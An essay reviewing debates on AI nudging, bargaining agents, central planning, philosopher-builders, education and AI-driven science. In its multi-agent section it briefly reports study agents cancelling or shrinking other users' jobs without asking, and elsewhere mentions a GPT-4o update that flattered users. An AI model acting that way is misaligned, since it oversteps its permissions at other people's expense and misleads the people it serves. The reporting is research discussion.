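Paternalism means steering or overriding people's choices for their own good. A nudge is a gentle form of it, such as enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein co-wrote *Nudge* and once ran the White House's regulatory office. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) proposes using AI to personalize nudges through "Choice Engines", which the law might authorize or require. He argues that they could respect autonomy while helping people overcome poor information and biases that hurt their future selves.

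McCord answers him in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* (2026). He imagines a Choice Engine for someone who eats sensibly all day and loses control at ten in the evening. The engine keeps every dish on the menu but reorders them at the right moment. McCord thinks the effectiveness of such a system would be its greatest danger.

Sunstein reads Mill and Hayek as saying that people should choose for themselves because they know their own circumstances best. That argument weakens if an AI knows those circumstances better. McCord replies with his argument about practice. He says that Mill also valued choosing because it improves people's judgment, and Hayek because it produces new knowledge.

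McCord then asks who sets the standard for Sunstein's engines, which steer people toward what they would choose if they were well informed and free of bias. The engine has to decide what counts as a bias and what counts as a preference. Each recommendation a person accepts also shapes what she wants next, so her wants and the engine's recommendations eventually match, a process McCord calls "constitutional drift". The engine would pass Sunstein's tests of whether she is better off and can still opt out throughout this process, yet she would be badly placed to notice if it began to serve someone else.

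This argument is strong for careers and medical treatment, where people often have no settled standard. It is weaker for the late-night eater. If she regrets her snacks every morning, she already has a standard of her own, and an engine that hides the crisps at her request is applying it.

His evidence for the drift is thin. He cites a 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues, which found that experienced programmers worked 19 percent slower with AI, and he says the programmers believed they were 24 percent faster. The programmers had forecast a 24 percent gain, and afterwards they estimated it at 20 percent. Both estimates were badly wrong, but the study measured speed, not independent judgment.

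Sunstein (2015), in *Nudges, Agency, and Abstraction*, had already answered critics of this kind by arguing that people always choose within some "choice architecture", since every menu has an order and every form has a default. McCord compares the engine's user with someone who weighs every trade-off herself, but the realistic alternative is often someone choosing among options a car dealer has arranged. McCord could reply that the engine, unlike a showroom, adapts to her weaknesses and can still influence her at home.

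The same point is a problem for McCord's own remedy. He wants builders to put some resistance back into their tools, and his colleague Philipp Koralus proposes AI agents that act like Socratic tutors, asking questions instead of giving answers. But an AI that makes people deliberate is steering them too. A question such as "What would your children think?" can influence people as strongly as any default. Kim's *Reflections from Aspen Institute's Socrates Seminar* reports that participants in a seminar McCord moderated asked how such questions could avoid becoming "another form of gentle control".

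McCord's distinction between a good teacher and a power that keeps people dependent gives part of an answer. It separates good steering from bad by its purpose, and researchers could test it by checking whether users reason better after they stop using the tool. But it doesn't eliminate steering. A reader of his lecture asked whether AI companies might offer a "cognitive friction" switch, which would leave the choice to the user. Somebody would still have to choose the default setting, which would itself nudge users.

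### Mumford's railways

Harry Law's *Autonomy or Empire* (Cosmos Institute, October 2025) discusses central control in terms of how technology is designed. It begins with Democracity, a model city with uniform housing and a central hub, shown at the 1939 New York World's Fair. The historian Lewis Mumford objected that planners had already settled where its residents would live, work and travel. Mumford called technologies "authoritarian" if they concentrate power and impose uniform routines, and "democratic" if they are small-scale, adaptable and open to people's own purposes.

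Railways could be either. The Russian state ran lines outward from St Petersburg and Moscow to move troops and bind the provinces to the capital. American lines stretched westward on private capital, subsidies and land grants, and they opened new markets to farmers and new land to migrants. Law concludes that institutions, regulations and habits decide which way a technology goes, and he finds both tendencies in AI:

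| Authoritarian features | Democratic features |
|---|---|
| The most capable models need computing clusters that cost billions | Universities, startups and hobbyists can adapt open models cheaply |
| A few companies and states set the direction of the field | Anyone with a browser can use a leading model for about $20 a month |
| Users defer to it, as when employers let software choose whom to interview | Developers can train medium-sized models across many locations |

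Law adds that cheap access doesn't give users control, since many people can use a technology that a few people govern. No single ruler planned the American railways in his example, yet the companies that built them fixed freight rates and lobbied legislatures, and in 1887 Congress created a commission to regulate them.

### Krier's bargaining agents

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, a guest essay from September 2025, Seb Krier argues that AI could make much central control unnecessary. The essay starts with externalities, the harms or benefits that one person's actions have for others. Governments usually deal with harmful ones through bans and taxes. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were easy, a polluter and a neighbour could strike a deal that left both better off. It is usually hard because people have to find everyone affected, negotiate and enforce the result, burdens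 that economists call transaction costs.

Krier wants to give everyone a personal AI agent that learns their preferences and bargains for them. If a family had an asthmatic child, their agent would charge diesel trucks to use their street. A truck's agent would pay or send the truck another way, while a woman in labour would pass free. For questions such as a neighbourhood's character, he would also allow votes in which wealth doesn't count.

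One of his examples is a developer who wants to put up an ugly building. Suppose, with invented figures, that the developer would pay up to $600,000 for the consent of five homeowners. The least they would accept is $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000 respectively, which adds up to $300,000, so a deal could benefit everyone. But if the developer signs up the first four for $200,000, the fifth, Eve, can hold out for $450,000. That would bring the total to $650,000, so the developer would walk away and everyone would lose the gains from a deal.

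Krier's solution is a voluntary bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters a minimum, and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer at a common price. If everyone must consent, that price has to be at least the highest minimum:

| Eve's stated minimum | Cost to the developer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 (honest) | $500,000 | Each homeowner gets $100,000 |
| $115,000 | $575,000 | Each homeowner gets $115,000 |
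| $130,000 | $650,000 | No deal |

Krier says that padding a number can't increase the payout, but in the second row it does. Only the fear of overshooting restrains Eve, as in ordinary haggling. Agents lower transaction costs, but that doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile deal between a buyer and a seller with private valuations unless an outsider subsidizes it.

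He also proposes further safeguards against holdouts. People who habitually overbid would lose voting weight or pay a fee proportional to the price they claim. At 2 percent a year, Eve would pay $2,000 on an honest claim of $100,000 and $9,000 on a claim of $450,000. A group that blocks a project would also have to compensate people harmed by the decision, such as tenants facing higher rents. These measures would discourage bluffing, but a widow who truly loves her view would have to pay as much as a speculator. And a homeowner who has to pay for refusing no longer has the right to refuse for free, so some authority must have taken that right away.

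Krier admits several limits in the second half of the essay:

- **Starting rights.** Someone must first decide whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet. He leaves this to existing law and democratic politics.
- **Inequality.** A poor farmer may sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash. Krier suggests public vouchers for agents, but these would not make the farmer richer.
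- **Political power.** Rulers can break their promises because nobody stands above them to enforce a contract. He hopes that automated audits would make this harder.
- **Catastrophe.** A terrorist with a pathogen isn't looking for a deal. The state must forbid such acts outright, and it must also run the courts that enforce everyone else's bargains.

Readers on the Cosmos Institute's page added that some friction is useful. An application that takes effort shows an employer that the applicant wants the job, but AI has made applications effortless. Another reader noted that people could already put prices on much of daily life and hate doing so.

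Krier's plan also fits badly with McCord's. In one of Krier's examples, a health insurer's agent offers a customer a lower premium for letting their own agent discourage sugary purchases. That arrangement is close to a Choice Engine, except that an insurer pays for it. Krier also wants agents to settle in seconds what neighbours now argue about at meetings, which are among the "forms" in which Tocqueville thought people learned to govern themselves. A society could spread its decisions across millions of agents while very few people deliberate.

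### Whether AI can plan an economy

Krier assumes no central planner could do the agents' work, and Alex Chalmers defends that assumption in the Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* (2026). In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to run the Soviet economy, and the economist Oskar Lange later thought a computer could solve the market's equations in under a second. Chalmers says both men mistook the problem for one of processing speed.

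His reason is that much economic knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it without being able to state it. A bank manager senses something is wrong when a borrower asks for more time, but couldn't list the cues. A model trained on such meetings would learn only from what somebody had chosen to record. Chalmers admits that people once said the same about driving, and that cars now drive themselves. He replies that driving is less ambiguous than dealing with people, and that AI "falters in complicated social reasoning games". A reader commented on the Cosmos Institute's page that such predictions have often been wrong over the past decade.

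Chalmers makes a better argument, that some knowledge doesn't exist until someone takes a risk. This argument doesn't depend on AI's current limits. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979, and people discovered that they wanted one, a preference no planner could have found in the data. Chalmers adds that an entrepreneur who guesses wrong loses his own capital, while a society that dismantles its price system may be unable to go back.

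Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for a volume from the National Bureau of Economic Research, argue that AI will nevertheless favour centralization. They model a business such as a café chain, with a headquarters and local managers. While only the managers know their neighbourhoods, the chain does best if they own their cafés, because ownership rewards them for learning more. Once AI can record that knowledge and send it to headquarters, the advantage can reverse. With *N* cafés, of which headquarters can process *K*, central ownership is better if

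λ > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)].

Here λ is how many times more a manager's extra effort yields when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and α is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could obtain alone. With ten cafés and an α of 0.5, again invented figures, λ must exceed about 8 to meet the condition if headquarters can process only two cafés. If AI lets headquarters process all ten, λ needs to be only slightly above 1.6.

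They point to retail, where central control began long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to direct when each shop mixed dough and handed out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent today. These examples show that information technology can accompany concentration, but they don't isolate the effect of AI.

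Both sides can be right, because a firm can centralize its own decisions and still have to sell in a market. With the Walkman, for example, Morita overruled his own company from the top, and customers then tested his guess. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) reported that Sunstein has also written about AI's limits as a planning tool. But refuting Glushkov doesn't remove the institute's worry that a few companies could make most of the decisions in an economy that still had prices.

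### How agents behave together

Experiments give Krier's vision mixed support. Imas and Krishnan gave each AI agent in a group one good and a goal of getting another, then let them barter. Two agents managed easily, but with eight to twelve the success rate fell below 50 percent. A central planner helped only slightly. Letting the agents issue IOUs helped little more, and the IOUs never became money. When the researchers set up an exchange with money, every agent got the good it was seeking. That supports Chalmers on the value of prices, but the agents didn't create the market themselves.

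*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings in which users competed for something scarce, such as clinic appointments or a computing budget. The teams did worse in all four. In the computing budget setting, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, while a single Opus 5 agent achieved 64 percent. When groups of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. Some GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking.

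These results count against the idea that easy communication is enough. They don't refute Krier, because the agents had no market in which to buy priority from one another. Nor do they show that one agent must serve everyone. Agents need common rules, but the rules can be modest. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives. This raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the single agent's 84.3 percent. When agents placed group orders, a check that blocked payment until the paying agent had read its messages fixed most of the failed runs.

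In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents in real markets to lower the costs of searching and contracting, but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to compare. They leave the net effect on welfare open.

### McCord on regulation

McCord doesn't want regulation to be the default answer to any of this. In his 2026 answers to readers of the Cosmos Institute, he calls the European Union's AI Act a "doctor-induced illness" that did almost nothing about the risks it was meant to reduce and created compliance costs only the largest companies can afford. He would rather work "further upstream", on what people build, fund and teach. In *Greatness and the Machine*, he adds that constitutional checks can't stop soft despotism because it isn't concentrated in one place where anyone could divide it. He also argues that a statute can't restore the habit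 of self-government to people who have lost it and is unnecessary for those who still have it.

He is right that compliance costs can protect large companies, and that no law can make someone think before accepting a suggestion. But he judged the AI Act too early, because its main rules for high-risk systems were not due to apply until August 2026 at the earliest. The cost problem is also a reason to write lighter rules for small firms rather than to do without rules.

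His claim that the new power has no centre is hard to reconcile with Law's essay, which describes a handful of companies and states directing the field. Some regulation is meant to break up that kind of power. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list merger control, rules that make rival systems work together, and rights to take one's data elsewhere as ways for the law to keep decisions dispersed. Krier's plan depends on similar rules. He expects competition to keep agents loyal because users can switch easily, but users will find it hard to leave an agent that has spent years learning their preferences if its maker keeps the record.

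McCord's choice between laws and habits also leaves out how people acquire the habits. Tocqueville admired the township and the jury as schools of self-government. Laws set up both and compel jurors to attend.

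## Education, science and the philosopher-builder

McCord would rather influence what people build than regulate it by law, so his plan depends on who the builders are. In the Cosmos Institute's *The Philosopher-Builder* (July 2025), he and Kushal Kansagra say that a builder's first duty is to decide what purpose to build for. A philosopher-builder does this and keeps re-examining the answer.

Their argument rests on the claim that every technical objective implies a moral one. Engineers who train a model to earn high ratings are treating what people want right now as what is good for them. Engineers who maximize "utility" are assuming that every human good can be measured on a single scale. A team that never discusses its aims still picks them up from its customers, social circle or favourite theory.

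An engineer could reply that she uses ratings because she can measure them, not because she thinks they capture the human good. That may be true, but it makes little difference to the product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered people excessively, and it partly blamed training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model flattered people even though nobody had decided that flattery was good for them. But users noticed the fault within days, without a theory of the good life.

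Benjamin Franklin is the essay's model. He founded a subscription library so that ordinary people could share books that only clergy and aristocrats had been able to collect. He equipped printers across the colonies, which gave dissenters a network that no single censor could shut down. He also left £2,000 to grow over two centuries, and asked Boston and Philadelphia to lend it to young tradesmen at interest. McCord and Kansagra say incorrectly that nobody could touch this money for the first hundred years. The loans suit their argument better, because the money did some good while it grew. Franklin usually took a third of his printers' profits, so he did combine profit and purpose.

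McCord calls the modern version of this work "philosophy to code". In his 2026 answers to Cosmos Institute readers, he says that the eighteenth century's proudest achievement was turning philosophy into law, and that today's builders must do the same with the software that governs daily life. An AI tutor built on this principle would treat higher test scores as a way to free up time for deeper inquiry. But unlike citizens, who can amend a constitution or sue under it, people who dislike an app's philosophy can usually only stop using it.

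### Whether good ends pay

McCord and Kansagra claim that "moral clarity creates market opportunities" and give three examples. Notion, an app for notes and documents, lets people arrange their material as they like. Substack lets writers own their subscriber lists and take them elsewhere. Traders pay for the Bloomberg terminal because it helps them make decisions, even though its crowded screen breaks the rules of modern design.

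These examples show that a company can respect its users' judgment and make money, but not that the two usually go together, because the essay picked all three companies after they had succeeded. A fair test would include companies with good aims that failed, and companies that got rich by exploiting people's weaknesses, such as makers of slot machines. It would also check whether the philosophy came first. At Notion it plausibly did, since co-founder Ivan Zhao credits computing pioneers such as Douglas Engelbart, who wanted computers to extend human thinking.

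The example of the Bloomberg terminal suggests when a product that serves good ends is likely to make money. Traders lose money on bad decisions, so they soon find out whether a tool helps, and their employers can afford a high price. Someone who asks a chatbot about their marriage can't measure its help that way and may be paying nothing. Substack is a mixed case. It takes a share of subscriptions, so it earns when its writers do, but the social feed it added in 2023 gives it a reason to keep readers scrolling.

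The institute knows this is a problem. *What will you build for?*, its notes on its first symposium, includes among the questions it leaves open how to put autonomy first while using capital markets to reach hundreds of millions of people. McCord told the 120 guests that nobody in the world was yet a philosopher-builder. A reader with over ten years in startups commented that founders tend to add their philosophy afterwards, and that "only survivors are permitted to pontificate". *Cosmos Grants are back!*, the institute's 2026 call for applications, says the projects need support partly because they may not match the commercial priorities of a for-profit lab. That is a good reason for a charity to fund them, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim about market opportunities.

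### DeliberationBench and Priori

The Cosmos Institute offers builders small grants of up to $10,000 and gives them 90 days to make a prototype, according to its *Cosmos Grants* page. When a reader asked McCord who was working on tools for better thinking, he named two projects the institute had funded.

The first, DeliberationBench, tests whether chatbots influence political opinions in a good way, without anyone having to say which opinions are good. Its standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. A random sample of citizens give their views, read balanced briefings, argue in small groups, question experts and then give their views again. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt propose in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that an AI's influence on a person should resemble that of such a poll.

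Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tried this with 4,088 Americans and six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. About three quarters discussed a policy topic with a model, for ten minutes on average, and the rest chatted about travel. Of those who discussed policy, 44 percent said the conversation had changed their views. Across 65 proposals, their average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in four earlier deliberative polls. The travel group showed no such pattern. The six models had similar effects.

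In the polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but it barely changed in the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this may be because chatbots tell people what they want to hear more than political opponents do, though they haven't tested this. Tocqueville would have had a simpler explanation, that the people in the polls had to face their fellow citizens.

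The result is reassuring about the direction of AI's influence but is little evidence about autonomy, since a slick advertisement for the better-informed side would push average opinion the same way. Kroner Dale and colleagues concede that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments, and they don't want developers to train models on the score. A test of autonomy would check whether people could give reasons for their new view and state the best case against it. Still, DeliberationBench does what *The Philosopher-Builder* asks, because its makers openly state and defend the moral standard their score represents.

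The second project, Steven Molotnikov's Priori, lets users adjust individual AI answers. Any AI answer involves choices that the user doesn't see, such as its tone, emphasis and assumed values. Priori shows these choices as controls beside the answer. Molotnikov and Cathy Fang of the MIT Media Lab are studying its effects on autonomy, but the institute has not yet reported any results.

Research on similar tools is mixed. In *DimSteer* (2026), people revised AI drafts using controls the system had found for each request. Compared with people who had to type instructions, they finished sooner, reported less mental effort and frustration, and felt about as successful. But saving effort is different from exercising judgment. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) is more worrying for Priori. Its participants liked seeing the assumptions an AI agent had made, but they became no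 better at telling whether its work was correct and were more confident when they were wrong. Molotnikov and Fang therefore need to measure how often Priori's users catch a choice they would have rejected, as well as how much in control they feel.

### Humboldt and the retraining trap

Controls like Priori's are useful only to people who have their own views to compare with the model's. In the Cosmos Institute's *You Are Not a Function* (April 2026), McCord discusses how people form such views. He begins in 1809, three years after Napoleon crushed the Prussian army. The diplomat Wilhelm von Humboldt designed a university in Berlin around *Bildung*, or "formation", even though Prussia seemed to need officers, administrators and engineers.

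McCord defines Bildung as the free and harmonious development of a person's powers into a consistent whole, through contact with things that offer resistance, such as a serious book or a gifted teacher. It can happen in any subject. A programmer undergoes a kind of Bildung by struggling with a hard design problem and coming out thinking differently about complexity, but not by merely learning a technique.

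McCord believes that Bildung also makes better doctors and engineers, but he refuses to justify it that way. A tree can supply good lumber, but it doesn't grow in order to become lumber. If education is valuable only for the job it leads to, it loses its value when a machine takes the job. He therefore calls retraining a trap, because someone who learns a new function each time a machine replaces them can expect to be replaced again. His example is the students who rushed into computer science because it looked safe, just before AI began to do the work they were training for.

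McCord raises the objection that only people without money worries can afford to put their own formation first. He grants that millions of people meet their duty to their families by being useful, but replies that they can't win the race to stay useful. Yet a bookkeeper who retrains as a dental hygienist and loses that job after eight years has still earned eight years' wages, which she would not have earned by taking a course on Plato. The reply also assumes that AI will reach each new occupation soon enough to make retraining pointless, and some occupations may last much longer than others.

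Humboldt had a better answer, which would give people both formation and a way to earn a living. He wanted every child, rich or poor, to have a general education first and vocational training afterwards. He thought a carpenter might benefit from learning Greek, just as a scholar might benefit from making tables. His university also had faculties of law, medicine and theology, which prepared students for professions.

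McCord's longer-term answer is leisure. Aristotle thought that the highest activities required *scholé*, free time for developing oneself, which in his world depended on the labour of slaves and other subordinates. But he also imagined shuttles that could weave by themselves and make slaves unnecessary. McCord thinks that AI could play a similar role and give everyone leisure. But a worker who loses her job to a machine has leisure only if she gets a share of what it produces, and McCord doesn't explain how she would get that share. He worries more about how people would use the time. Aristotle had seen people with leisure chase money and bodily pleasure, and people used to letting AI guide their decisions may do no better.

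He also doubts that universities can provide the formation people would need. The philosopher Jennifer Frey built an honours college around great books at the University of Tulsa, which then removed her and restructured the college. A reader suggested that such reforms keep failing because universities are held accountable for how many graduates get jobs or places in graduate school.

McCord ends by claiming that people who use AI well today rely on judgment they formed before it was everywhere. They learned to read, argue and concentrate when they couldn't easily hand these tasks to a machine. He calls this an "afterglow" and compares it to Nietzsche's view that secular liberals were living on the moral capital of a Christianity they had abandoned. The claim may be right, but today's good users are poor evidence for it. Everyone who was an adult by 2022 formed their judgment before chatbots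 became common, including the people who use them badly. A proper test would compare these adults with people who grew up with AI, most of whom are still in education. The tutoring trials suggest that the result will depend on how those students used it.

### Discovery and understanding

Scientists already face the question of what to do when a machine can do their work. In *Science Needs Scientists*, a guest essay from March 2026, the physicist Iulia Georgescu says she once promoted AI for research but now thinks people confuse discovery with understanding. Earlier scientific instruments extended what scientists could see or calculate. AI can also combine hundreds of different kinds of sources into one conclusion, which she calls "integration". The more sources it combines, the harder it is for scientists to retrace how the evidence led to the result, so AI may increasingly determine what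 they conclude.

Georgescu borrows the philosopher Henk de Regt's idea that a theory is intelligible to scientists who have the skills to use it fruitfully. She infers that understanding still depends on human investigators. Readers asked why another AI system couldn't have those skills, and the definition allows for that. It still implies the narrower conclusion that people won't understand a discovery unless some of them learn to work with it, whatever machines may understand.

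In April 2026, McCord told readers of the Cosmos Institute that he expected AI to produce new results within existing frameworks, especially in mathematics, where software can check a proof. He was less sure that AI could create a new framework, which requires judging which anomalies matter and which questions are worth building a field around. The Cosmos Institute's *AI and the Republic of Science*, notes from a seminar, similarly argues that if science lacks good questions more than it lacks results, AI may speed up the wrong part.

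A much harder test came on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) singles out an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns problems so hard to solve exactly that people settle for approximations. One such problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. An algorithm from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8 percent of the maximum number of links. The proof implies that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard, so computer scientists don't expect any fast method to do it.

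Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for as long as he had known her, and she said that the AI had invented a completely new construction. That is hard to dismiss as "powerful normal science", McCord's phrase for the sphere result he discussed in April. But the proof does not show that AI can create a framework, because Khot supplied the question and other people built the theory that made it important. The construction would come closer to a new framework if it led mathematicians to ask different questions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reports that an AI disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, released in May, had inspired further work by August.

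The proof supports Georgescu more clearly. Software had checked it, but no human had understood it when it appeared. Moshkovitz said it read like the work of someone on psychedelics, full of references to earlier research without an explanation of how they applied. People then had to start working out why the theorem was true. As rumours of the AI proof spread, three computer scientists had hurried to publish a milestone of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

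### Research judgment

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of what McCord calls scientific judgment. They divide research taste into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and they measure the last two. They gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and compared the models' attempts with the best attempts by 24 human experts. A researcher who matches the best expert's score with half the computing for experiments counts as having twice the taste. By this measure, the leading models' taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

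Such fast improvement weakens part of McCord's doubt. A model has to recognise which results are worth following up to get more out of fewer experiments, at least when someone else has chosen the problem. McCord had in mind the harder task of choosing the problem, which TasteVal doesn't measure.

Anthropic came closer with a test called TASTE, in which models judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, matched the human verdicts 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic estimates that human researchers would match them 77 percent of the time. However, the experts' first opinions agreed with those of other researchers in only 53 percent of cases. Agreement rose only after they discussed their scores and the team dropped the less confident scores. This supports McCord's view that nobody yet knows how to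 evaluate this kind of judgment well, but also makes it harder to claim that human scientists are reliably good at it.

No one can tell within a few months whether a result has created a new framework. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, and most astronomers took more than half a century to accept it.
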